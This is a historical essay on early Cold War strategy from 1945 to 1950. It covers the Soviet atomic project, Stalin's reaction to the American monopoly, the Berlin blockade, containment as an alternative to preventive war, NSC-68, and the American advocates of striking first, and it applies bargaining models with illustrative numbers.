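Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov describe in *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project* how the government founded a bomb design center at Sarov, the Soviet counterpart to Los Alamos, in April 1946. Its staff had high wages, good housing and extra food while the rest of the country was still on ration cards. Official documents called the bombs "jet engines", and Sarov disappeared from every map published in the Soviet Union.

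The project's leaders decided in 1946 to copy the American designs as closely as possible, which let them set a very tight schedule. The designers had ten days to write the specifications and a year to design the main parts, while builders were still putting up the laboratories. Goncharov and colleagues, who were helping to prepare the official Russian edition of these documents, insist that Soviet scientists checked the stolen information with their own full set of experiments and calculations. But the project still had to produce plutonium, and the reactor at Chelyabinsk-40 started up five months after the first bomb was due. This probably explains most of the bomb's twenty-month delay.

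The Soviet government hid its progress much more carefully than its intention. Bas and Coe's model predicts this kind of secrecy. *Stalin, the Politburo, and the Onset of the Cold War 1945-1946* (Resis 1988) recounts a November 1945 speech in which Molotov said that no country could keep a technical secret for long, and promised that the Soviet Union would have atomic energy "and many other things".

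The Soviet government did not announce its successful nuclear test in August 1949. It had no plutonium for a second bomb until November, so instead of deterring the United States, an announcement might only have told Washington that it had a few weeks left to attack before the Soviet Union had a usable bomb.

### Protection before the bomb

Until it had its own bomb, the Soviet Union's best protection was an army that could overrun Western Europe. It kept this ability while demobilising most of its soldiers. According to von Geldern's *Veterans Return*, the army released 8.5 million of its roughly eleven million soldiers in the three years after the war, starting with the oldest. David Isby says in *Stalin's Cold War Military Machine* (1991), the Naval Historical Center's record of a colloquium, that the number of divisions fell from 590 to 158.

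The Soviet army could grow again quickly. Many divisions had shrunk to regiments inside other divisions, and commanders could turn them back into divisions on mobilisation. A US Army study of 1946 projected that by 1948 the Soviet Union could have 84 divisions facing Europe after five days of mobilisation and 270 after thirty. Even so, *NATO in the Beholder's Eye* (Mastny, 2002) concludes that Stalin demobilised more than Western governments were prepared to believe, because he felt secure.

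In 1989 the Soviet military published its 1946 war plan for the forces in Germany, which were to hold off a Western offensive while reinforcements arrived. Isby warns against concluding that the army was purely defensive, since it had won the war with Germany by defending first and then attacking. The publication also suited Mikhail Gorbachev's government, which was then promoting a "defensive doctrine". Holloway finds from fragmentary evidence that by 1950 Soviet planners imagined much the same war as the Americans. In both versions, American bombers would attack with atomic weapons but fail to defeat the Soviet Union, while Soviet armies pushed the Western powers out of Europe and the Middle East.

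This army made an American preventive war less attractive, but it is less clear that Stalin kept it for that reason. George Kennan, then ambassador in Moscow, gave other explanations in a 1952 dispatch to Washington, *The Soviet Union and the Atlantic Pact*. He wrote that Russian governments had always kept large armies, which were cheap, helped to control young men and frightened the neighbours. He did not include the American bomb among his reasons. The army's effect on American calculations may have been partly a by-product of habit.

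The air defences were a more direct response to the bomb. Avey (2019) reports in *Tempting Fate* that Soviet military plans of late 1946 and early 1947 included repelling an atomic air attack. The military improved its fighters, radar and anti-aircraft guns, began research on anti-aircraft missiles and studied how to attack American air bases in Europe and Asia. On 30 June 1948, six days after the full blockade of Berlin began and before the American B-29s reached Britain, the Politburo approved new anti-aircraft forces, chiefly for Moscow. General Georgy Lobov, who commanded an air division, remembered that when a crisis broke out on the Iranian border, Stalin moved all the jet fighter divisions to the Moscow area.

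Stalin belittled the bomb in public, telling an interviewer in September 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war. In private he called the bomb a "powerful thing", and in 1950 he worried that a few bombs could destroy Moscow. Andrei Zhdanov, one of his closest lieutenants, ran a campaign against atomic weapons that was meant to embarrass the United States and calm the Soviet Union's allies. Avey interprets this as an effort to make nuclear threats look useless and nuclear attacks politically damaging. It would also have given American leaders more reason to avoid a preventive war, if they cared what the world thought of them.

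### Reassurance and "tenacity"

Stalin tried reassurance at first. On 15 September 1945, less than four weeks after signing the atomic decree, he told a group of American congressmen that the Soviet Union would demobilise, concentrate on rebuilding and soon withdraw its troops from Eastern Europe. He also wanted a six-billion-dollar loan. According to Resis, he told Senator Claude Pepper that same day that his people were too tired to make war on anybody.

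Some of this proved true, as the army did shrink and Soviet troops left Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, among other places. But at least thirty divisions were still in Eastern Europe in 1949. Stalin had also told Yugoslav Communists in April 1945 that the Soviet Union would recover in fifteen or twenty years and then "have another go at it". When a rising state asks for patience, a declining one fears that it will use the time to grow stronger and then fight.

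Stalin's diplomats took a hard line at a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945. The Americans had hoped the bomb would make the Soviets more flexible. Holloway argues that it had the opposite effect because Stalin expected the United States to use the bomb to extract concessions and thought any sign of weakness would invite more pressure. In December Stalin described his policy as one of "tenacity and steadfastness". In the election campaign of February 1946, Georgy Malenkov, a possible successor to Stalin, warned foreigners that the Soviet people were not easily frightened. The campaign speeches were for Soviet voters, but many Western officials took the return of militant language as a sign of new expansion.

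In Fearon's model, a rising state that fears an attack makes concessions to gain time. In Holloway's account, Stalin had a reason not to, because each concession would have shown the Americans that the bomb worked as a threat. Refusing was rational if he thought American pressure was much more likely than war. If he was wrong, his refusals made war more likely by confirming what American leaders suspected about him.

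### Iran, Turkey and other probes

Stalin made many demands outside the territory his armies held, but he usually dropped them when the Western powers refused. Avey describes several cases.

| Date | Soviet move | Western answer | What the Soviet Union then did |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | Asks for an occupation zone in Japan | Truman refuses | Forbids its ships and aircraft to go towards Hokkaido |
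| 1945–47 | Seeks a role in running Italy and its former colonies | The United States refuses | Signs the peace treaty with Italy in February 1947 |
| March 1946 | Keeps troops in Iran after the agreed date for leaving | Iran goes to the United Nations and seeks American help | Withdraws by May |
| August 1946 | Demands a new treaty on the Turkish Straits and moves modest forces nearby | Turkey refuses, with American and British support | Drops the demand |

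When Iran later went back on an oil agreement, the Soviet troops did not return. Stalin also told the French and Italian Communists to work inside coalition governments and gave the Greek Communists little support.

These moves look less reckless given how little force stood behind them. A state that expects to be stronger in a few years can still make demands now if it stops before anyone has to fight. Stalin learned from each probe how firmly the Americans would resist, at a low risk of war. But the probes also hurt him in a way he may not have expected, since the pressure on Turkey was one of the reasons for the Truman Doctrine.

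### The Berlin blockade

Berlin was a far more serious challenge, and Stalin made it while the United States was rapidly building bombs and he had none. The Western plans for Germany explain the timing. The Marshall Plan depended on German industry, and from February 1948 the United States, Britain and France met in London to plan a West German state. Andrei Smirnov, a Soviet Foreign Ministry official, had warned in October 1947 that western Germany and its resources would end up in a Western bloc. In March 1948 he urged measures to disrupt the Western plans rather than just hinder them.

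Soviet authorities began that month by cutting the number of trains to Berlin. They reported to Moscow with satisfaction that Germans thought the Americans and British had retreated. On 18 June the Americans announced a new currency for the western zones. Soviet forces closed the roads the next day and the railways and waterways on 24 June.

The currency was only a small part of the dispute. On 3 August Stalin told the Western ambassadors that if they set up a German government there would be nothing left to discuss. He hoped they would negotiate over all of Germany in order to stay in Berlin. If they left instead, he would have a firmer hold on the east, and their withdrawal would discredit the United States in Western Europe.

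This evidence supports Copeland's view that Stalin acted because he foresaw a loss. On the eve of the blockade, Molotov said that if the Soviets lost in Germany, they would have lost the war. Kennan also thought the blockade was a reaction to setbacks. He compared the western sectors of Berlin to a pocket of enemy troops, which an army can leave behind its lines while advancing but not while defending. Waiting for the Soviet bomb would not have helped, because by the time it was ready, the West German state was only weeks from taking shape.

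Stalin limited what his forces did during the Berlin blockade. They left the air corridors open and did not jam Western radar. Soviet officers kept working at the joint air safety centre, which managed the flights that were defeating the blockade. The western sectors also went on trading with the Soviet zone. In October 1948 an American intelligence office reported that this trade still met most of the sectors' needs, although this was partly because the Soviet authorities could not seal the boundary completely. Soviet troops in Germany made no preparations for an attack.

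Officials on both sides had doubted that an airlift could feed the city. When it succeeded, Stalin gave up the blockade in return for another meeting of foreign ministers, where the Soviet Union accepted a duty to keep the land and water routes open. Until then the Western powers had struggled to show they had any right to use them. The Soviet Union therefore lost ground on Berlin as well as on Germany.

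### How much did the bomb restrain Stalin?

Avey attributes these limits partly to the American monopoly. He argues that a state without nuclear weapons can challenge a nuclear power if it keeps the danger to that power small enough that using the bomb would not be worthwhile. A challenger with strong conventional forces has to be especially careful. The Soviet armies protected their country from attack, but the Americans had little except atomic weapons to stop them, so Stalin had good reason to think that any real war would be an atomic one.

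Vasquez and Owsiak (2025) disagree, arguing in *The Berlin Crises* that atomic weapons played no obvious role in 1948, since fear of them did not stop Stalin from starting the crisis. They think it stayed peaceful largely because neither he nor Truman wanted another world war so soon. The B-29s that the Americans sent to Britain in July do not show whether atomic weapons mattered, because Soviet behaviour did not change after they arrived. Avey's explanation is that Soviet leaders learned nothing new from the aircraft, because they already assumed the United States would use the bomb in a war. They probably also knew that these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs.

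We cannot tell from the blockade's limits which of these views is right, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose Stalin valued stopping the West German state at 1 and a war at −L. Suppose also that a partial blockade had a 40% chance of success and a 1% chance of causing a war, and that attacking the airlift would have raised those chances to 80% and 10%. The partial blockade would then be worth 0.4 − 0.01L to him, and attacking the airlift would be worth 0.8 − 0.1L.

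The partial blockade is the better choice when L, Stalin's loss from a war, is above about 4.4, and it is worth trying as long as L is below 40. If his loss would have been 4 in a war without atomic weapons, and the American bombs doubled it to 8, the bombs were the reason he left the aircraft alone. If his loss would have been 10 even without the bombs, he would have left the aircraft alone anyway. The higher figure is quite plausible after the Soviet losses in the war with Germany.

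Holloway argues that the bomb made Stalin more cautious about using force and less willing to compromise. He specifies where each effect should appear, which makes his account easier to refute than one that merely predicts both caution and stubbornness. The record mostly fits, since Soviet diplomats were obstinate at conferences and Soviet soldiers avoided shooting at Americans.

If the American monopoly held Stalin back, the Soviet test that ended it should have made him bolder. Yet on 24 September 1949, less than four weeks after the test, the Politburo told the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, not to attack the South. Stalin changed his mind in January 1950, but Holloway thinks the Communist victory in China mattered more to him than a bomb programme that still had very little plutonium.

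### What Stalin thought about an American attack

The available records suggest that Stalin did not expect an attack soon after the war. According to a Polish memorandum that Mastny cites, Stalin told the Polish party leader, Władysław Gomułka, in late 1945 that he was "completely certain" there would be no war. He said that agitation for peace had disarmed the Western armies and that they would not fight. In September 1946 Zhdanov reported that Stalin still ruled out a war in the near future.

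These remarks suggest that Stalin did not believe in the danger of preventive war, which helps to explain why it did not deter the crash programme. They also fit the first half of Spaniel's argument, that American exhaustion gave Moscow a safe period in which to build. There is less evidence that Stalin expected this period to end. After the 1949 test he remarked that if the bomb had come a year or eighteen months later, the Americans might have tried one out on the Soviet Union. But he said this after his scientists had succeeded, and he may have exaggerated the danger they had removed.

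Stalin was more consistently afraid of pressure. After Truman told him about the American test in July 1945, he complained to Beria that Truman was trying to dominate. Soviet officials did notice American talk of war. The ambassador in Washington reported it in 1946, and in June 1948 the embassy protested about a *Newsweek* article in which the head of Strategic Air Command discussed destroying Soviet cities. Soviet intelligence also obtained secret American and British war plans. If accurate, the copies would have shown Stalin what would happen if he attacked the West, but not an American intention to strike first.

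This evidence has large gaps. Avey finds little direct evidence that Soviet leaders discussed the bomb when deciding on the blockade, and he has to rely heavily on American records of meetings and on historians who have used Russian archives. Some of the most vivid testimony is recollection, such as Gromyko's account that the General Staff was in despair at the thought of ten or fifteen American bombs falling on Soviet cities. The Special Committee's papers run to more than 300,000 pages, but they mostly concern how to build a bomb and may contain little about Berlin.

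Historians are also unsure how much Stalin knew about the size of the American arsenal. Mastny thinks Soviet intelligence had an accurate idea of the number of bombs, which would mean Stalin was better informed than the American officers who wrote the first war plans. If he knew in September 1946 that the United States had only about ten bombs, his public scorn for the bomb that month was partly sincere.

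## Containment as a substitute for preventive war

Stalin feared American pressure more than an American attack, and if Dale Copeland is right, he understood Truman's government fairly well. In his 2000 book, Copeland argued that Truman had taken a hard line by mid-1945 to limit Soviet growth, knowing that this could start a spiral of hostility. In Copeland's account, Truman held back from war because the United States was so far ahead in economic and potential power that it could expect to win an arms race, which made racing a better first step than fighting.

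In this account the United States behaved like a declining state, but used milder measures than war. Walker's *Strategies of Prevention* (2008) describes a range of "preventive action" from doing nothing, through concessions, containment and coercive diplomacy, to preventive war. Walker studied how Britain, Russia and the United States dealt with relative decline from 1816 onwards and found that declining states usually preferred responses without military force.

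### Copeland's evidence for 1945

Copeland's documents include wartime forecasts of Soviet growth, such as Leahy's letter of 1944 and the Office of Strategic Services paper of April 1945. The paper advised taking precautions before Soviet intentions became clear. That advice matters to the theory because a government that acts before it has evidence of hostility is responding to its rival's power rather than its behaviour.

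Truman was blunt with Soviet officials from the start. On 23 April 1945, eleven days after he took office, he scolded Molotov over Poland. American Heritage's *A Good Way To Pick A Fight* (2025) repeats Truman's own account, in which Molotov protested that nobody had ever talked to him like that and Truman answered, "Carry out your agreements". In May Truman's officials cut off lend-lease, the wartime supply programme, so abruptly that ships bound for the Soviet Union turned round at sea, though Truman soon restored part of it. In August the Soviet Union asked for a loan of a billion dollars, and the State Department later said it had mislaid the request.

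At Yalta in February 1945, Roosevelt accepted $20 billion in German reparations, half of it for the Soviet Union, as a basis for discussion, but at Potsdam in July the Americans refused to name a sum. Instead, each power would take what it wanted from its own zone. The Soviet Union would also get 10% of the surplus industrial equipment in the western zones, plus another 15% in exchange for food and raw materials. In May 1946 the American commander in Germany stopped reparations deliveries from his zone.

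Henry Stimson, Truman's Secretary of War, warned him of the danger of a spiral on 11 September 1945, writing that Soviet distrust would grow if the Americans kept negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip". Stimson wanted to approach Moscow directly about controlling the bomb. A month later Truman told reporters that the United States would not share the engineering know-how.

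In *A World Safe for Commerce* (2024), Copeland moved the origins of the Cold War back to 1943–45 and gave more weight to trade. He argues that great powers compete mainly over commerce, and that whether they are friendly or hostile depends mostly on their expectations about future trade and investment. According to a review from the Independent Institute, he argues that Roosevelt wanted to secure future trade with countries outside either side's control. The United States restricted lend-lease and moved resources to Western Europe, which led Soviet leaders to expect less trade, and relations began to cool. Copeland's older theory emphasised American fear of Soviet growth, while in the newer one both governments fear for their economic future. Refusing credits to a rival therefore slows its growth but also gives it a reason to become more hostile.

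### How each measure acted on the power shift

In the bargaining models, a declining state facing a large shift in power can reduce the shift instead of fighting. In the formula for very patient states, a war that destroys 27% of the stake is worth starting only if the shift is larger than 0.37. A shift of 0.4 would lead to war, but not if arms and alliances cut it to 0.3. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell considers this a reason to doubt that shifts large enough to cause war are common, because a state can usually spend more on arms when it sees its rival growing.

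| Measure | How it reduced the shift | Its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing credits, cutting reparations, restricting exports (1945–49) | Slowed Soviet recovery | The Soviet Union rebuilt mainly from its own resources and its own zone of Germany |
| Marshall Plan and West German state (1947–49) | Kept Western European industry growing and out of Soviet hands | Alarmed Stalin, who blockaded Berlin |
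| North Atlantic Treaty (1949) | Made it harder for Moscow to intimidate one country at a time | Few troops stood behind it before 1951 |
| More atomic bombs (from 1948) | Raised the damage the United States could do in a war | Could not protect American cities |
| Hydrogen bomb (from 1950) | Prevented a Soviet lead in a new weapon | The Soviet Union built one too |
| Larger army and air force (from 1950) | Improved the chance of holding Western Europe | Cost far more than all the rest |

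Kennan, who was planning policy at the State Department by 1947, counted five centres of industrial power: the United States, Britain, the Rhine valley, the Soviet Union and Japan. He wanted the Soviet Union to control no more than the one it already had. Western Europe was the largest economy the Soviet Union could have gained. By Maddison's estimates, it produced almost as much in 1950 as the United States and nearly three times as much as the Soviet Union, so control of it would immediately have given the Soviet Union a larger economy than the United States had. The Marshall Plan cost about $13 billion over four years, roughly what the United States spent on defence in the year to June 1949.

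American leaders planned to defend Europe only until they had built France and West Germany into what *Stuck Onshore* (2024) quotes as a "solid power mass" that could face the Soviet Union alone, after which American troops could go home. Schuessler and Shifrinson (2019) make the same point about the "third force" that Truman and Eisenhower hoped would emerge from European integration. Containment looked cheaper to officials who expected Europeans to take over most of the cost. But arming West Germany would have confronted the Soviet Union with a rising power, and some allied governments worried in 1950 that Moscow might attack before the new German army was ready.

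Slowing a rival can also backfire. In *When Deterrence Fails*, Schram (2020) models a state that can accept a rival's rise, fight, or slow its growth with low-level operations that he calls "hassling". The rising state does not know how well its opponent can hassle, so it does not know how fast it can grow before provoking a response. In the model, a stronger ability to hassle can make outcomes worse, because the rising state changes its behaviour too.

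### The hydrogen bomb

The decision to build the hydrogen bomb fits Copeland's idea of an arms race better than anything Truman did in 1945. After the Soviet test of August 1949, American officials expected Moscow to pursue the hydrogen bomb next. At the end of October, the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme. Six of the eight present thought the United States should never build such a bomb. They argued that its atomic bombs were enough to answer any Soviet attack, and that holding back would set an example.

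The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed asking all countries to promise not to develop the weapon. They thought that no one could finish it without a test, which other countries would very probably detect. This was an offer to bargain over future power, and it needed far less trust than the Baruch Plan because nobody would have had to inspect mines or factories. But a test would have revealed cheating only near the end of development, when the cheater was well ahead. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or stupidity.

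Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, in a meeting of about seven minutes, after he asked his advisers whether the Russians could make one and they said yes. The first American test of a full hydrogen device, on 1 November 1952, yielded 10.4 megatons, about two and a half times the combined yield of the entire American stockpile in mid-1949.

Truman was responding to what the Soviet Union might soon be able to do, which is the motive Copeland's theory requires. The American lead was short. The Soviet Union tested its own full hydrogen bomb three years later, and American cities were then in more danger than before. Truman may still have chosen correctly if the alternative was that only Stalin had the weapon.

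### NSC-68 and the cost of rearming

On the day he made the hydrogen bomb decision, Truman also ordered the review that became NSC-68. Paul Nitze, who had succeeded Kennan as the State Department's head of policy planning, led the drafting between February and April 1950. The paper rejected preventive war and urged a rapid build-up of American and allied strength instead. According to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze told colleagues in February that the Soviet Union was taking greater risks because its leaders believed American power was fading. The Soviets had the bomb and their production had recovered to its prewar level, and he thought their confidence was justified.

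Nitze, who wrote most of the case for rearming in 1950, did not accept that American arms might frighten Moscow into hostility. He brought in Oppenheimer, Conant and others who had some sympathy for that view, but they did not persuade him. He thought Soviet probing had begun when the United States disarmed in 1945, and that weakness was more provocative than arms. Leaders in Copeland's theory, by contrast, foresee the spiral of hostility and accept it.

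Nitze's group had in mind about $50 billion a year, but he left the figure out of NSC 68 because, as he admitted in 1953, other officials would not have signed the paper with it included. Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, had promised Truman to keep spending down. When Nitze began to present the conclusions at a meeting on 22 March, Johnson said he did not want to hear them and stormed out. Truman received the paper on 7 April and approved it only after North Korea invaded the South.

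The federal accounts show how little the United States spent on defence before then.

| Year to June | Defence spending (billions of dollars) | Share of national output |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 9.1 | about 3.5% |
| 1949 | 13.2 | about 5% |
| 1950 | 13.7 | about 5% |
| 1951 | 23.6 | about 7% |
| 1952 | 46.1 | about 13% |
| 1953 | 52.8 | about 14% |
| 1955 | 42.7 | about 11% |

Nitze's unwritten figure turned out to be very close to the peak.

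### When deterring costs more than fighting

Rearmament reduces the shift in power but makes peace more expensive. In Powell's model of arms spending, where the winner takes both countries' output and can then disarm, a very patient state attacks if

p(1 − d) > r − m.

Here r is its share of the two countries' combined output and m is the part of that output it spends on its own arms, so r − m is what it has left to enjoy in peace. The left side is its chance of winning after arming for an attack, multiplied by what survives the war.

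In 1949 the United States produced about 74% of the two countries' combined output. With defence at 5% of American output, m was just under 4% of the combined total, and peace was worth about 0.70. If the chance of winning was 0.8, a war was worth starting only if it permanently destroyed less than about 12% of combined output. If the chance was 0.6, no war was worth starting, even one that destroyed nothing, because the United States already had more than it could expect to win. If defence took 14% of American output, as it did in 1953, the 12% threshold would rise to about 20%, but a war with a 0.6 chance of winning would still not be worth starting.

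American leaders wanted to be safe without a huge military budget, not to acquire Soviet factories. With certain victory and no benefit beyond that saving, war would have been worthwhile if it permanently cost less than 5% of American output, based on the 1949 military budget, or less than 14%, based on the 1953 budget. These limits are generous because they assume the United States could send its army home after winning, but occupying the Soviet Union would have required a very large army.

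During the monopoly, deterrence cost too little to be much of a reason for war. Its cost had nearly tripled by 1953, the year Eisenhower wrote his worried letter to Dulles. Even so, Truman was unwilling to pay much for containment. In late 1948 the service chiefs first asked for about $30 billion for the following year, and he held them to about $14.4 billion.

### Containment as a way to learn about a rival

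Containment may also prevent war by helping the declining state learn what its rival wants. In Copeland's theory, a rising state's reassurances count for little because a hostile state would offer them too. Yoder (2019), in *Hedging for Better Bets*, shows that a declining state can avoid this problem by containing its rival to a limited extent even while the rival cooperates. A hostile rival then gains less by pretending to be friendly, so cooperation is better evidence of friendly intentions.

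Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hostile rising state could gain 4 by seizing what it wants now, or 10 by cooperating until it is strong. It will cooperate, just as a friendly state would, so a declining state that initially saw a 50% chance of hostility has no reason to change its estimate. If it would attack whenever that chance was above 30%, it attacks. Now suppose limited containment reduces the later gain from 10 to 3. Most hostile states would then take the 4 at once, which reveals their hostility. If nine in ten do so, a state that still cooperates has only about a 9% chance of being hostile, and the declining state has no reason to attack it.

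In the model, containment can replace preventive war even when the power shift is large, though it creates some rivalry between states that could have been friends. Preventive war remains rational only when the declining state already knows that the rising state's aims are incompatible with its own.

That exception limits how much of 1945–49 the theory can explain. By 1947 most of Truman's advisers thought they knew what Stalin wanted, and NSC-68 described a Soviet "design" for the world. Yoder's mechanism could explain why nobody seriously wanted war in 1945, when Soviet aims were still in doubt. After 1947 the restraint must have had another cause, such as the cost of a war or the belief that containment was working.

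It is also unclear how much Soviet conduct could have revealed about Soviet aims. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) argues that reassurance is hard partly because the available gestures harm even an honest government. For example, a state that gives up a chance to expand easily may lose territory that would have protected it. By this reasoning, even a Soviet government with no wider ambitions might have held on to Poland, because Germany had invaded through it in 1941. American officials therefore could not easily tell from Soviet control of Poland whether the Soviet government had wider ambitions.

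In *The Uncertainty of Decline*, a 2013 thesis that Copeland helped advise, Yoder treated the American withdrawal from Eastern Europe as a test that revealed Soviet intentions. He used the wartime alliance as an example of a declining state not trying to hold back its rival. He also found that leaders were mostly unaware that such policies gave them information, so if containment did this after 1945, it was largely by accident.

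### Did policy harden as early as 1945?

Many of Truman's actions in 1945 look more like accommodation of the Soviet Union than the start of containment. In May he sent Harry Hopkins, formerly Roosevelt's closest aide, to Moscow to settle the quarrel over Poland, and in July he recognised a Polish government that Communists dominated. The same month American troops handed over the parts of Saxony and Thuringia they had captured to the Soviet army, although Churchill had wanted them to stay while the Allies bargained. *Faces of Power* describes Truman at Potsdam as doing little more than endorse the division into spheres of influence that Roosevelt and Churchill had worked out with Stalin. In April 1946 he was still publicly calling the United States an umpire between Britain and the Soviet Union.

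Historians therefore tend to place the change later. Crockatt (1989), in *The United States and the Cold War 1941-53*, calls 1946 the turning point. Miscamble (2007), in *From Roosevelt to Truman*, thinks Truman at first tried to continue Roosevelt's policy of cooperation and gave it up only gradually.

The economic measures of 1945 also have simpler explanations. Congress had forbidden the use of lend-lease for postwar rebuilding, so the programme had to stop when the fighting ended. Truman and his Secretary of State, Byrnes, remembered that American loans had paid Germany's reparations in the 1920s and did not want American taxpayers to pay them again.

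Copeland's side has some good replies. Truman wanted Soviet help against Japan until August 1945, which gave him a reason to be polite. American troops left Saxony and Thuringia under an agreement that also let the Americans into Berlin. The hardening of American policy may also have begun before Truman. American Heritage quotes Roosevelt telling a friend on 23 March 1945, "We can't do business with Stalin", which fits Copeland's later book better than it fits the idea that Truman reversed Roosevelt's policy.

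The evidence supports an early date for containment in credits, reparations and atomic secrets, which the United States could withhold without spending money or committing soldiers. For measures that required either, 1947 is more accurate, and American demobilisation in 1945–46 worked against containment. A government convinced that it faced deep decline would probably have kept more of its army.

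### Was Soviet growth the motive?

Leffler (2010), in *The emergence of an American grand strategy, 1945–1952*, gives a different account of what frightened Truman's government. In 1945 the United States had two-thirds of the world's gold reserves and half of its manufacturing capacity, but its leaders still feared another depression and thought that only open world trade could prevent one. Closed trading blocs had wrecked world trade in the 1930s, and many people in Europe and Asia were drawn to state planning.

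Leffler's *A Preponderance of Power* (1992) adds a strategic fear to the economic one. Officials worried that an adversary might dominate Europe and Asia and combine their resources, and that hunger and political collapse would let it do so without a war. The officials Leffler describes think about potential power as much as Copeland's do. But Leffler argues that the danger was the fall of Western Europe, which economic aid could prevent, whereas in Copeland's argument the Soviet Union was going to grow in any case.

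These motives imply different policies. A government afraid of Soviet growth should have concentrated on holding the Soviet economy back, and one afraid of collapse in Europe should have concentrated on European recovery. Most American money went to Europe, and the United States did relatively little to the Soviet economy beyond refusing to help it. Copeland could answer that a declining state has no good way of stopping a continental economy from growing, so strengthening the countries around it was the best available policy under either motive. That is a fair answer, but it means the pattern of spending cannot show that he is right.

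Other historians question the focus on power. Cardwell connects NSC-68 with the "dollar gap", the shortage of dollars with which other countries could buy American goods, and thinks American leaders wanted to save a liberal economic order more than to contain the Soviet Union. In *Reflections on Melvyn Leffler's Long Career* (Edel, Hazelton and colleagues, 2018), Jeffrey Meiser asks how anyone can explain the sweeping language of the Truman Doctrine without domestic politics. Sarah Paine complains in the same collection that American policymakers, and occasionally the historians who study them, play "one-sided tennis" by looking only at the American side. Her complaint also applies to Copeland's account of 1945, since Truman was partly responding to Soviet conduct in Poland and Romania.

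### Could the theory have failed here?

Copeland's forecast depends on what leaders expected, so anyone who infers those expectations from the policy the leaders chose can make the forecast fit any outcome. The 2024 version does not remove this problem. The Independent Institute review notes that Copeland sorts causes into those that propel, facilitate, constrain, accelerate, reinforce or distort, which allows almost any mixture. Another review, *A World Safe for Commerce* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, adds that he classifies states by how rational they are and how much they care about security but seldom uses the classification.

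The theory makes one testable prediction, that American policy should harden when officials expect to lose power, whether or not the Soviet Union has just done something threatening. The Soviet atomic test is the best case for checking this because it changed the balance of power suddenly and unmistakably. As the theory predicts, Truman expanded the production of bomb material in October 1949 and approved work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950.

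Truman did not rearm until the Korean War. Ojserkis, in *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race*, finds that in May 1950 Truman sent Congress the lowest military budget proposal of the postwar period and asked whether the Defense Department could cut another half a billion dollars from it. The build-up began within weeks of North Korea's attack on 25 June, and Ojserkis thinks the decisive worry was what the attack implied about Soviet intentions in Central Europe. On this account, the expensive part of the arms race was a response to Soviet behaviour, after Stalin had allowed the war, and only the cheaper part followed the shift in power.

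Truman gave conflicting accounts of whether the United States would have rearmed without the Korean War. In 1951 he told Congress that it should have rearmed even without the war, and would have done so on a smaller scale. In January 1953 he told a journalist that the invasion of South Korea had been the greatest mistake of Stalin's career, because without it the Americans would have disarmed completely, as they had after the First World War.

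## Advocates of preventive war, democratic politics and the refusal to attack

While Truman's government was rebuilding Western Europe, a few Americans wanted it to attack the Soviet Union instead, or at least threaten to. Brodie, whom Gentile quotes, remembered them as a "very small but earnest minority". Their access to the president matters more than their number. If nobody near him wanted a preventive war, the theories of decline are wrong about how leaders react to decline. If some did and lost the argument, the theories were right that decline tempts leaders to attack, and the expected toll of a war or the country's politics may have decided the outcome.

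### The advocates

In January 1946 General Groves sent Congress a memorandum on the army of the future. He saw two acceptable outcomes, in which either every country accepted an enforceable ban on atomic weapons or the United States and its allies kept "an exclusive supremacy in the field". He wrote that a realistic country would not let a power it did not fully trust make such weapons, and would destroy its ability to make them before it became a threat. He proposed no plan or date. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, also cites a September 1945 interview in which Groves suggested attacking Soviet research facilities if Moscow refused the Baruch Plan. That plan did not exist until June 1946, so the memorandum is more reliable evidence.

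Several air force leaders argued bluntly for striking first. General Henry Arnold, the wartime head of the Army Air Forces, told a reporter in early 1946 that the way to defend against an atomic bomb was to "hit it before it starts". General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College from 1947, argued that an enemy who built a force "intended for our eventual destruction" had already committed an act of war, so destroying that force would be self-defence. The generals had an interest in this view, because striking first would favour their service over the others. But Admiral Ralph Ofstie of the Navy also recommended an atomic preventive war, in a secret memorandum of April 1948.

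During the monopoly, preventive war came closest to official policy in the final report of the board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini. The December 1947 report urged the United States to redefine aggression and to be ready to attack before a potential enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff bracketed these passages when they sent the report to the White House, and noted that the decision was a political one for the president. According to Gentile, they made no attempt to discredit the proposal. Forrestal's covering letter described a law, which Congress never passed, that would have obliged the president, after consulting the cabinet, to order "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. Such an order would have been preemptive if an attack really was on its way, but under Anderson's definition of an act of war, building a bomb would have been enough to trigger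 it.

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to use its monopoly to make Moscow accept international control of atomic weapons, and accepted that this might mean war. Churchill, then leader of the opposition, and William Bullitt, a former American ambassador to Moscow, were among the most hawkish voices. None of the three was in government, so none could order an attack.

An ultimatum sounds milder than an attack, but it needs almost the same willingness to fight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that carrying on as before is worth 0 to the United States, a Soviet surrender of the bomb programme is worth 5, war is worth −3, and backing down after Moscow refuses an ultimatum is worth −1. Backing down is then better than fighting, so a Soviet government that knows these values will refuse. The threat is believable only if war is worth more than −1. If war is worth more than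 0, the United States would gain by attacking even without an ultimatum. An ultimatum therefore helps a government that would not otherwise attack only if it thinks war slightly worse than peace. (A bluff might still have worked on a Soviet government that was unsure of American intentions.)

The table lists some of the main proposals, mostly from RAND's account. The Soviet test of August 1949 falls between the third and fourth rows.

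| Date | Who | Position | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1946 | Leslie Groves | Head of the Manhattan Project | Atomic supremacy, unless all countries accept an enforceable ban |
| December 1947 | Bikini evaluation board | Advised the Joint Chiefs | Readiness to strike before an enemy can do serious damage |
| June 1948 | Air War College | Faculty and students | Attack with weapons of mass destruction before the Soviet Union has them |
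| August 1950 | Francis Matthews | Secretary of the Navy | War, if necessary, to force other countries to keep the peace |
| November 1950 | Walter Bedell Smith | Director of the CIA | Asked the National Security Council when the United States would deal with Moscow directly |
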